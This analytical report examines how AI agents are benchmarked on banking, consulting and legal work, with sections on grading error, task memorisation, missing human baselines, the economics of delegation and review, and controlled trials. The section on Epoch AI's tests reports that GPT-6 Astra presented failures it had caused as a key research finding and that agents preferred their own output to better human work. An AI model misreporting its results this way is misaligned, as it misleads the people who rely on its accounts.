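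The judge has an error rate of 8 per cent, and on this benchmark one wrong decision fails the whole task. If it made such errors independently on each of four criteria, a perfect agent would pass only 0.92⁴, or about 72 per cent, of the tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84 per cent, so the judge must make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on the labelled sample, or its mistakes must fall mostly on the same tasks. Even so, the judge probably failed some of the remaining 16 per cent by mistake.

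The new judge's penalties lowered some older models' Pass@1 scores by more than 20 per cent, despite the warning in their instructions, but did not lower the scores of most of the newest models. Anyone who runs the original tasks with the original judge will still get inflated scores for models that hedge.

Other benchmarks also have grading problems. The judge for BankerToolBench is consistent, as its scores vary by only about 0.4 points when it marks the same work again, but the bankers whose marking it imitates disagreed with each other on about 15 per cent of the criteria. On GDPval, human graders agreed on which of two pieces of work was better only about 70 per cent of the time, according to the notes for the Justified Posteriors episode. A model could therefore win or lose many comparisons because of the graders' taste.

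### Short tasks and few files

Lau and colleagues criticise the banking tasks on APEX-Agents, which take a person 1.36 hours on average, against five hours for an assignment on BankerToolBench. Only 17 per cent of the APEX-Agents tasks require a file, and their rubrics typically have fewer than three criteria. The bankers who worked with Lau and colleagues also complained that APEX-Agents left out essential parts of a junior banker's job.

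Version 1.1 only partly addresses this. A quarter of its banking tasks now require a file, and the rest still ask for a short message. Analysts do get such requests, but an agent can send the right price-earnings ratio without leaving a calculation that someone could reopen and update when the share price moves the next day. BankerToolBench grades the method and checks that the spreadsheet carries it out correctly. According to Lau and colleagues, APEX-Agents does neither.

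Benchmark makers can also set the difficulty more or less where they like. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November that covers eleven fields, including finance and law, and the best model scored 12 per cent. Scores depend on the pass mark as much as on the tasks. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study in which models reached a "minimally sufficient" grade on about 65 per cent of tasks in late 2025, but their chance of reaching a "superior" grade never exceeded 50 per cent. Those models are now a year old, but a stricter pass mark would lower today's scores too.

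### Public tasks and new tasks

OpenAI published some of GDPval's tasks. Mercor runs models on 213 of them and on 132 new tasks it wrote in the same style. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3 per cent on the public tasks and 75.8 per cent on the new ones.

| Model, November 2026 | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's new tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 points |
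| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | 15.6 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | 17.9 points |

The second column can't be an average over the old and new tasks, although Mercor labels it a score on the "extended" benchmark. On a chart-reading test, Mercor added 150 tasks to 5,000 and the best model's score fell by eight points. Adding so few tasks could not lower a combined average that much.

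Models may score higher on the public tasks because they have learned them, either from text that entered their training data or from close imitations that developers trained them on. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, or the new rubrics it wrote may be stricter. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since a twelve-point swing would be rare with 132 tasks, and all five models' scores dropped.

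Mercor's other extended benchmarks don't settle whether memorisation explains the GDPval gap. Scores fell on most of them, in some cases by much more than on GDPval. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a command line, Opus 5.5 fell from 83.5 to 47.5 per cent. But on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test, Claude Opus 5 rose from 52.0 to 61.0 per cent, so Mercor's questions there were presumably easier. If new tasks can differ that much in difficulty, the GDPval gap can't be treated as a measure of memorisation. The differences between models suggest memorisation more strongly, because harder tasks would tend to lower all the scores by similar amounts, while memorisation would affect some models more than others. Even so, a spread of eight points among five models could be partly noise.

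Mercor has published no such comparison for APEX-Agents, where it would be most useful. Mercor says in its FAQ that it keeps the full task set for its benchmarks private so that nobody can train on it. But Brand and Burnham list all 480 original APEX-Agents tasks as public, and Bennett and colleagues have posted version 1.1 online for anyone to run. A developer could have trained on these tasks, on purpose or by accident, and readers can't tell from the published scores whether that happened.

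### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Testing agents on an organisation's real work, judged by its usual standard, avoids many of these problems. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this with his own job in February, and the agents failed all of his tasks. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he argued that more people should run such tests regularly.

Epoch AI then built a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

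In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each scoring 65 per cent on the rubric Epoch AI would use for an employee, where 100 per cent means it would be fine to automate the task. They warn against reading this as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

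Some of the mistakes would worry any manager. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An analyst would make the same kind of mistake by reporting an error caused by a broken spreadsheet link as a finding about the client.

The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own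 output to better work by people.

The result is less absolute than "none on any task" suggests, because Epoch AI drops tasks that agents have mastered, leaving those they can't yet do. Before the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The test is also small and covers none of the three professions, and its graders may be harsh because they are judging whether software can do their colleagues' jobs. But it includes work that APEX-Agents mostly leaves out, such as choosing an experiment or deciding which result to lead with. These tasks would be more familiar to consultants than to bankers.

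### Missing human scores

Most benchmarks for banking, consulting and law publish no human score alongside the models' scores. The main exception is OpenAI's GDPval, which compares each piece of work with an expert's. Later versions that use a model to grade the work, or that rank models against each other, lack this comparison. Experts did 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks to check the time estimates, but Mercor's leaderboard lists only models. Bankers completed every BankerToolBench assignment and their files became the reference answers, but Lau and colleagues chart pass rates only for models.

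Readers can't tell whether a score of 84 per cent on APEX-Agents is better or worse than a human expert would get, because they have no human score to compare it with. Such scores exist for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Artificial Analysis notes that experts with doctorates get 65 per cent right and skilled non-experts 34 per cent. The best model on Mercor's list scores 96.2 per cent, so it has passed the experts on this kind of question.

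The missing human score matters most where one error fails the whole task. Suppose a good associate meets 95 per cent of criteria and makes mistakes independently of each other. The associate would pass a task with four criteria 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), but would pass one of Harvey's legal tasks, which have about 60 criteria, less than 5 per cent of the time. Even an associate who met 99 per cent of criteria would pass only 55 per cent of the time. Real mistakes cluster, so these pass rates are too low. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of the criteria on Harvey's tasks, which would give a pass rate of about 10 per cent if its errors were independent, but it passed 27 per cent. Although low, that rate might be close to what a tired associate achieves on a first draft.

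Human scores would also show which mistakes people don't make. According to the Justified Posteriors notes, 2.7 per cent of the model's losses in the original GDPval comparisons came from catastrophic errors, such as recommending fraud or insulting a customer. The podcast's hosts presume that people make such errors much less often. A pass rate counts these errors the same as rounding mistakes.

### Who makes the benchmarks

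Nearly all of these tests come from companies with something to sell to AI developers or to the professions.

| Benchmark | Maker | Commercial interest | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | Sells expert-written training data to AI developers | None on its leaderboard |
| BankerToolBench | Handshake AI | Supplies training data to AI developers | None charted with the models' pass rates |
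| GDPval | OpenAI | Sells models that the benchmark ranks | Yes, in OpenAI's own comparisons |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Harvey | Sells AI agents to law firms | None on Mercor's leaderboard |
| RedlineBench | Crosby and micro1 | Sell legal AI services and training data | None on Mercor's leaderboard |

Mercor advertises more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks on the same page as its leaderboards. A large gap between scores on public and new tasks is good for that business, because it suggests that developers need fresh data. Lau and colleagues, who criticise Mercor's banking tasks, work for one of its competitors. OpenAI benefits when its models score well on GDPval. Harvey may benefit from low scores, which suggest that law firms need a specialised product and not just a general model.

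These interests don't make the scores wrong. Mercor publishes its tasks and evaluation software, and Artificial Analysis got a similar score for Gemini 3.5 Flash when it ran the original benchmark itself. A benchmark's maker has more influence over what goes into the test than over the scores, and another company can't correct for that by rerunning the same tasks. The criticisms by Lau and colleagues also deserve attention because anyone can count how many tasks require a file.

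### Whether the scores still track usefulness

Despite listing these faults, Brand and Burnham still expect progress on the benchmarks to go together with real usefulness. Better agents should help more with isolated tasks, even if they can't take over a whole job. Epoch AI's own experience offers some support for this. General benchmark scores rose through 2026, and Epoch AI handed part of its chart-making to agents that year. The best average score on its own tasks also rose from 65 per cent in October to 82 per cent in November, although the tasks may have changed between rounds.

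The scores are much less reliable for choosing between two good models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks but were 17 points apart on its real work. A firm can reasonably take a year's rise in scores as a sign that agents have become more useful, but to choose an agent, it would do better to try several on its own past projects, ideally ones that never appeared online.

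The scores show that:

- the best agents can usually find or calculate a short, well-defined answer in the files of a finished project, and they do so far more often than in January 2026;
- complete sets of banking files were much harder for the agents of April 2026, and long legal documents without a single omission are still hard for the best agents in November;
- the tasks, software, judge and pass mark can each change a score by several points or more.

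The scores do not show:

- how often a competent junior would pass the same tasks;
- how an agent would cope with a changing brief, an impatient client or a question that the client should have asked;
- whether the best models would do as well on tasks that their developers had never seen;
- how much time a firm would save once somebody had checked the work.

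## From pass rates to hours saved

An agent that passes 84 per cent of its tasks doesn't save 84 per cent of an analyst's time, because somebody still has to write the instructions, check the results and redo the failed work. A firm that can estimate how long each step takes can use the pass rate to estimate the hours saved.

### The expected time of a delegated task

Suppose a task takes H hours by hand. A banker who delegates it spends I hours writing instructions and R hours reviewing the result. With probability p the work passes and the banker is finished. Otherwise the banker does the whole task by hand after all. The expected time is:

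T = I + R + (1 − p) × H

Bankers needed five hours on average for an assignment in BankerToolBench, so let H be 5, and suppose instructions take a quarter of an hour and review takes an hour. The best APEX-Agents score in January 2026 was 24 per cent. At that pass rate, T is 0.25 + 1 + 0.76 × 5 = 5.05 hours, three minutes longer than working by hand. At November's 84 per cent, T is 0.25 + 1 + 0.16 × 5 = 2.05 hours, a saving of 59 per cent.

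Delegation breaks even at a pass rate of p = (I + R) / H, which is 25 per cent here. Above that, each additional ten percentage points saves another half an hour. Even with a perfect agent, the banker would spend 1.25 hours on instructions and review, so the saving can't exceed 75 per cent. At a pass rate of 84 per cent, instructions and review take up about 60 per cent of the banker's remaining time.

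The example's pass rates come from APEX-Agents, where the tasks are much shorter. If a 1.8-hour task needed as much time for instructions and review, the break-even pass rate would be 69 per cent, and an agent that passed 84 per cent would save only about 15 per cent of the time. But checking a single ratio takes much less than an hour, so the saving depends on how long the review takes relative to the task.

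Estimates of H may also be too high. Vidgen and colleagues checked a sample of tasks and found that the estimates were about a quarter too high. If the five-hour task really takes four hours, the break-even pass rate rises to 31 per cent, and the saving at an 84 per cent pass rate falls from 59 to 53 per cent.

### OpenAI's estimates from 2025

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) used almost the same formula to estimate what models would save on OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a piece of work. GPT-5 produced its files about 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39 per cent of the time. If an expert reviews every file and redoes the other 61 per cent, each task takes about 360 minutes on average, which is 1.12 times faster than working alone.

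| Model (2025) | Share of comparisons won | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Cost reduction, one try | Cost reduction, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

Figures below 1 mean that the expert would have done better without the model, as was the case with GPT-4o.

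Some of the assumptions are unfavourable to the models, since a tie counts as a failure and every failure means starting again from nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculated the GPT-5 estimate without them. If every rejected file were trivially easy to fix, the speed-up would be 3.56 times, so the true figure lies between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit doesn't depend on the quality of GPT-5's work, because review alone takes 109 minutes, 27 per cent of the 404 minutes an expert needs to do the task. OpenAI had announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure covers only the time the model itself takes.

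Other assumptions favour the models. Patwardhan and colleagues do not count the time spent writing instructions, and they acknowledge leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as recommending fraud.

These estimates are for models that are now more than a year old. By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 matched or beat the expert in 83 per cent of comparisons. If review time stays the same and ties count as passes, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.2 times.

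### Work that is nearly right

The formula treats failed work as worthless, but people often repair it. In the study by Lau and colleagues, bankers judged that none of the agents' work could be sent unchanged. If light edits (13 per cent of the work) take half an hour, moderate edits (19 per cent) an hour and a half, major rework (41 per cent) three hours and replacing unusable work (27 per cent) the full five hours, the average repair takes 2.9 hours and the total is 4.2 hours, a saving of 16 per cent. The repair times are invented, but the example shows that an agent can save time without a single full pass.

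This matters more for long documents, because full passes become rare even when nearly everything is right. If an agent meets each criterion 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it meets all 50 criteria on a list only about 22 per cent of the time (0.97⁵⁰).

Agents pass more tasks than that in practice because their errors tend to fall in the same tasks. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6 per cent of the criteria on Harvey's legal tasks and fully passed 16 per cent of the tasks, according to Vals AI. That is the pass rate one would expect with 33 independent criteria per task, although the rubrics have about 60. The same calculation gives about 35 for Gemini 4 Argon, which led the test. On APEX-Agents in January, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5 per cent of criteria and passed 24 per cent of tasks, the rate one would expect with one and a half independent criteria per task rather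 than four.

Errors cluster partly because some tasks are harder in every part and partly because a single misreading can cause an attempt to fail several criteria. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between its five grading criteria across 210 attempts.

Gemini 4 Argon missed 3.7 per cent of the criteria, or about two per task. Since it passed 27 per cent of tasks outright, the documents that failed must have averaged about three faults each. A lawyer who knew where the faults were could probably fix them in half an hour. In the five-hour example, with an hour of review, the task would then take 1.6 hours in total, a saving of 68 per cent. If review took three hours, the saving would drop to 28 per cent. The time saved on a long document therefore depends more on how long it takes to find the faults than on how long it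 takes to fix them.

### Errors that the reviewer misses

So far the reviewer has caught everything. Let s be the share of failed tasks on which the reviewer notices the problem, and C the hours that an error costs once it has reached the client. The expected time becomes:

T = I + R + (1 − p) × [s × H + (1 − s) × C]

Two hypothetical agents attempt the five-hour task. Agent A passes more often than Agent B, but its errors look plausible and the reviewer spots only half of them. Agent B's errors are more obvious. An error that reaches the client takes 60 hours to deal with, perhaps because several people have to rebuild a valuation and explain it.

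| | Agent A | Agent B | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 84% | 60% | – |
| Failures the reviewer spots | 50% | 95% | – |
| Hours until the work goes to the client | 1.65 | 3.15 | 5.00 |
| Tasks that go out with an error | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Expected hours, including errors | 6.45 | 4.35 | 5.00 |

Agent A looks much better on a timesheet but is worse than having no agent. Its reviewer also appears faster because nobody spends time fixing the errors the reviewer missed.

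Lijo proposes reporting this trade-off as the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. Agent A saves 3.35 hours and adds 0.08 errors per task, so it is worthwhile only if the average error causes a loss worth less than about 42 hours of work. Agent A is therefore a reasonable choice for an internal draft but a bad one for a figure in a purchase agreement.

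The table understates the time needed to work by hand, though, because it counts no errors in that work. If 3 per cent of it went out with an error of the same size, working by hand would take 6.8 hours and using agent A about 6.6. The lack of human scores on the benchmarks matters here too, because a firm that doesn't know its juniors' error rate can't tell whether an agent makes things worse.

There is also little evidence on how often reviewers catch agents' errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that the New York courts' rules on AI rely on careful human review even though no study of legal AI measures how likely a reviewer is to catch a mistake. A database of court cases with invented citations and similar errors lists more than 2,200 incidents, but it includes only errors that somebody noticed.

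Williams distinguishes invented citations, which a lawyer can look up, from missing authorities or facts, which leave no trace in the document. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. If that were always so, R would equal H for due diligence, and delegating it could never save time.

This seems too strong, since an experienced lawyer who sees no mention of leases in a report on a retailer will ask about them. But it fits the results of *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. A lawyer checking for a missing change-of-control clause also has to notice an omission, though a data room differs from a psychology paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms,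 which also take up a reviewer's time.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Review time depends on how carefully people check. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time on average if the agent is wrong more than 0.85 per cent of the time.

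Above that threshold, the best checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so it falls slowly as agents improve. With Lijo's figures, it is about 22 minutes for an agent that fails 76 per cent of the time and about 15 minutes for one that fails 16 per cent of the time. Errors reach the client at the same rate in both cases, 0.85 per cent, because the reviewer spends less time checking the better agent's work. In this model a better agent makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough that nobody needs to check. Proving that an agent is that good would take about 350 consecutive drafts, all checked and all correct.

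The model assumes at most one important error per draft, so it doesn't fit a legal memo with three. Lijo tested its main warning, which is about trust, with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked short financial briefs against company filings. Thirty per cent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the correct error rate, it looked up all nine figures in the brief and no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up about two figures, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with an error. It corrected every wrong figure it looked up. The test involved no people, but a vice president who checks less because of a leaderboard score could easily make the same mistake.

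Employees may also have good reasons of their own to check too little. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check, and a firm that bears more of the loss when the work fails. An analyst who skips a check saves an evening but may lose the bank a client. In the model, a rational worker's choices can leave the firm worse off than before it had agents. Small differences in how well workers spot errors also produce large differences in behaviour, with some checking everything and others nothing.

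Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a broader argument, also theoretical, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of doing a task falls with the price of computing, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience, so verification comes to limit how much useful work an economy can produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that checking 53 pieces of research written by agents would take one person about 160 working days, assuming three days per item.

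Firms could use other agents to review an agent's work. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), ten models each corrected 45 completed audit workpapers, and all ten raised the average score, although some workpapers got worse. Grupen and colleagues report that on Harvey's legal tasks in May, when the best model fully passed only 7.1 per cent, agents that checked and revised their own drafts had a full-pass rate 1.5 points higher. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the AI they check. Litvak's results suggest that this overlap is only partial, since the pooled reviewers found 22 more errors than the best one alone. For now, AI review looks useful for shortening human review but not reliable enough to replace it.

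### Second attempts and running costs

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate that letting GPT-5 retry failed tasks raises its speed-up from 1.12 to 1.39 times, assuming that each attempt has the same chance of success. Gemini 3 Flash's January results on APEX-Agents contradict that assumption. It passed 13.4 per cent of the tasks every time and another 23.3 per cent only some of the time. Its overall pass rate was 24 per cent, so it must have passed the second group on about 45 per cent of attempts. After one failed attempt, the next therefore had at most a 9 per cent chance of passing.

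In the five-hour example, reviewing a second attempt takes an hour and saves at most 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 hours, so the banker should give up on the agent after the first failure unless the review has shown what to change in the instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues expect such feedback to raise the success rate, but their figures don't include this effect.

Running costs matter much less. The best model on Harvey's tasks cost about $51 per task in May, according to Grupen and colleagues. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the leading model in July cost about $19, and in November Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 in the Vals AI test. The three tests differ, so the fall is only approximate. An associate who earns $400,000 for 1,800 billed hours costs the firm $222 an hour, so $10.55 pays for less than three minutes of the associate's time and $51 pays for about 14. Gemini 4 Argon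 took 29 minutes per task, which matters little if the lawyer has other work to do in the meantime.

### From one task to a working week

A 59 per cent saving on one task is a much smaller saving across a whole job. The professionals Vidgen and colleagues surveyed spent 47 per cent of their time on core work. If agents halved that time, they would free about 24 per cent of the week, or nine and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The same person could then do about 31 per cent more work in the same hours, provided everything else grew in proportion. Even an agent that did all the core work and needed no checking would free less than half the week.

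Agents can't halve the time spent on every core task, because some core work is talking to clients and reviewing colleagues. Excluding those two activities reduces the time freed for the surveyed consultants to about 18 per cent of the week.

The halving must also account for time spent on review. If agents halve the time it takes to produce core work, but checking takes 27 per cent of the original time, as in OpenAI's figures, the net saving on that work is 23 per cent, which frees about 11 per cent of the week.

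The analyst saves time, but a vice president may do the reviewing. If the reviewer's hour costs twice as much as the analyst's, the break-even pass rate in the five-hour example rises from 25 to 45 per cent, and the saving at an 84 per cent pass rate falls from 59 to 39 per cent. But vice presidents already check their analysts' models, so only the extra review should count. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the review of human work, which understates the savings in a firm with several layers of checking.

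The volume of work may be a bigger problem for senior staff. Analysts who need two hours instead of five to build a model could build more than twice as many, and someone senior would have to read them all. The extra planning, delegating and checking that Brand and Burnham expect would fall mostly on engagement managers and vice presidents, who are already the busiest people on many projects.

Saved time also tends to fill up with other work. One more hour of meetings a day would use up more than half of the nine and a half hours. A managing director who learns that a merger model now takes about two hours may ask for three versions instead of one, and the analyst would then spend just over six hours on a job that used to take five.

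## Controlled experiments with consultants, lawyers and bankers

Estimates of the time an agent saves depend on guesses about how long people take to instruct it, check its work and fix its mistakes. A randomised trial avoids much of this guesswork. Researchers randomly choose who can use an AI tool and compare the groups' speed and quality of work, so the difference can't come from keener or more capable people having adopted the tool first.

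Researchers have run controlled experiments with more than a thousand consultants and other office professionals and more than 600 law students. There seems to be no published experiment with investment bankers or inside a law firm. Nearly all the finished experiments tested chat assistants, which people consult while doing the work themselves, rather than agents that do the whole task.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

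Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Most participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. A control group worked without AI, and everyone else had one of 13 chat models. In one task, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's inaccurate report on opening a textile factory in Greece and write the analyst a feedback email. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer, or $30 if experienced people in the same field graded it at least 5 out of 7.

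People with AI got an average grade of 3.9, against 3.3 for those without it. Merali also reports that they earned 81 per cent more per minute, but their average time fell by only about two and a half minutes, from roughly 27. The margin of error runs from six minutes faster to a minute and a half slower.

The two results differ because a few very fast people pull up average earnings per minute. If two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, they each earn 50 cents a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 55, the average time is still 30 minutes, but average earnings per minute more than triple, to $1.64. The 81 per cent figure also depends on a baseline that Merali adjusted for profession and task. Unadjusted average earnings rose by 50 per cent, from $0.98 to $1.47 a minute. A firm that pays salaries should care more about average time than average earnings per minute.

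AI raised grades by 0.8 points on analysis and writing. On tasks that involved other software, such as building a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was 0.3 points and could have been due to chance. The chat models had little access to such software, so this result is a poor guide to today's agents.

Merali found that participants without AI scored 3.5 on the analysis and writing tasks, while those with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. The models' own answers, graded without human editing, scored from about 3.3 for the weaker models to more than 6 for the best. People therefore improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. Those with strong models lost money by doing so, since a grade of 5 doubled their pay.

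Merali had only 109 of these unassisted answers, from 11 models, so each model's score is rough. Participants doing a half-hour task for a stranger may also have taken less care than an associate writing a memo for a partner. Still, calculations about delegation assume that a reviewer's changes improve the work, and in this trial they often didn't.

Merali's main finding is that each year of progress in AI models cuts task time by 8 per cent. I would be wary of this estimate.

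The trend line treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the slope is the difference between having AI and not having it. Among AI users alone, those whose model had ten times the training compute finished about 6 per cent sooner, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Law firms and banks

Lawyers at Ashurst, a London law firm, took about half the usual time to write first drafts of briefs when they used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says* (2024). Ashurst ran the trial itself, and it isn't clear whether the firm assigned lawyers to the tools at random.

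*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an even smaller test, in which four software lawyers used AI to check dataset licences. They saved a lot of time, but the researchers did not measure any change in accuracy. The paper's own randomised trial covered the review of default judgments, which courts enter against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, in this case over debts. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited and highlighted passages were faster and more accurate. Reviewing default judgments is somewhat like routine due diligence, but has little in common with negotiating a purchase agreement.

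In finance, the trials closest to bankers' work are about reading documents. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned analysts tasks that involved extracting data from thousands of pages of large banks' public disclosures. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) covers document and data tasks at a central bank and financial regulator. Neither trial involves a deal or a merger model. Most bankers in Lau and colleagues' study said they were willing to build on an agent's draft, but that is an opinion, not a measurement of time saved.

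Trials of agents are at an early stage. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, an entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, describes an experiment that Harvard Business School researchers planned for February 2026 at a large company to compare ways of designing agents. Analysis Group, an economics consultancy, has launched a randomised experiment on whether structured guidance helps its staff use AI for literature reviews. H&Z, another consultancy, compares no AI, generative AI and agents in *From Gen AI to AI Agents*, but it advises clients on AI and so has a commercial interest in the result.

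### A reasoning model and a legal research tool

The most detailed evidence on legal work comes from students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools that were new in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview is a model that plans its answer before writing it, and Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, searches legal sources and bases its answers on what it finds.

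In one experiment, 127 students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan each did six assignments of the kind a first- or second-year associate gets. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists them: an email to a client, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, and a letter about whether a non-compete clause was enforceable. Every student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in a random rotation. Because each student worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between students affect the comparison less.

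Law professors graded accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism on a scale of 1 to 7, without knowing which tool a student had used. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results for each tool. The number of hallucinations in work done without AI comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime*, a press release that quotes the paper.

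| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Gain in productivity | – | 38–115% | 34–140% |
| Hallucinations, such as invented cases | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Productivity here means the grade divided by the minutes spent. The gains look too large beside the other rows. Even if o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving had come on the same assignment, productivity would have risen by 78 per cent (1.28 / 0.72), not 140. The likely reason, as with Merali's 81 per cent, is that averaging each student's ratio gives great weight to whoever finished fastest. The 2026 journal version gives a range of 50 to 130 per cent. The separate figures for time and quality are a better guide.

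The hallucination counts are small, given that students completed about 254 assignments under each condition. There were three hallucinations with the tool that searches legal sources and four without AI, which is not a meaningful difference. There were eleven with o1-preview, but a gap at least that wide from the unaided students would arise about one time in eight even if the model were no more prone to error than they were. The results are somewhat reassuring about tools that search legal sources, but they give reason to be suspicious of models that don't.

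Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Quality rose mainly on assignments related to lawsuits and not on the non-disclosure agreement, which was the only transactional task of the six and so the closest to corporate law (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). One short contract is weak evidence, but the result gives little reason to expect the gains in litigation to carry over to deals.

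The trial has some weaknesses. Students reported their own times, and they knew when they had AI. The researchers registered their plan in December 2024, six weeks after the trial ended (AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, 2024), so we can't tell from the registration whether they chose their measures in advance. Two law firms helped fund the work, and OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their tools.

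### Other trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported an earlier trial, the first randomised one of AI in legal analysis, with 59 students and GPT-4. The students worked much faster with the model, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Schwarcz and colleagues credit the better results of their later trial to newer models. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the two trials used different tasks.

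A later trial points the same way. Four Minnesota professors, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, gave about 100 students a problem in an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four stages:

1. In up to 75 minutes, students wrote a memo that combined five sources into one account of the legal rule. Half of them had to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had no AI.
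2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had up to an hour to apply the rule to a client's case, without AI but with their own first memo to hand.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

Students with AI did 50 to 70 per cent better on the first memo and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on the client's case, which everyone worked on without AI. The professors had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the early help gave students a better understanding of the law. But those students also had a better memo to work from, which might explain the gain without any improvement in reasoning. The final revision helped students with weak drafts but made some strong drafts worse.

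How people use the tool matters as well. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which law students read legal complaints with AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time taken by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Summaries may save little time because careful readers go back to the original anyway.

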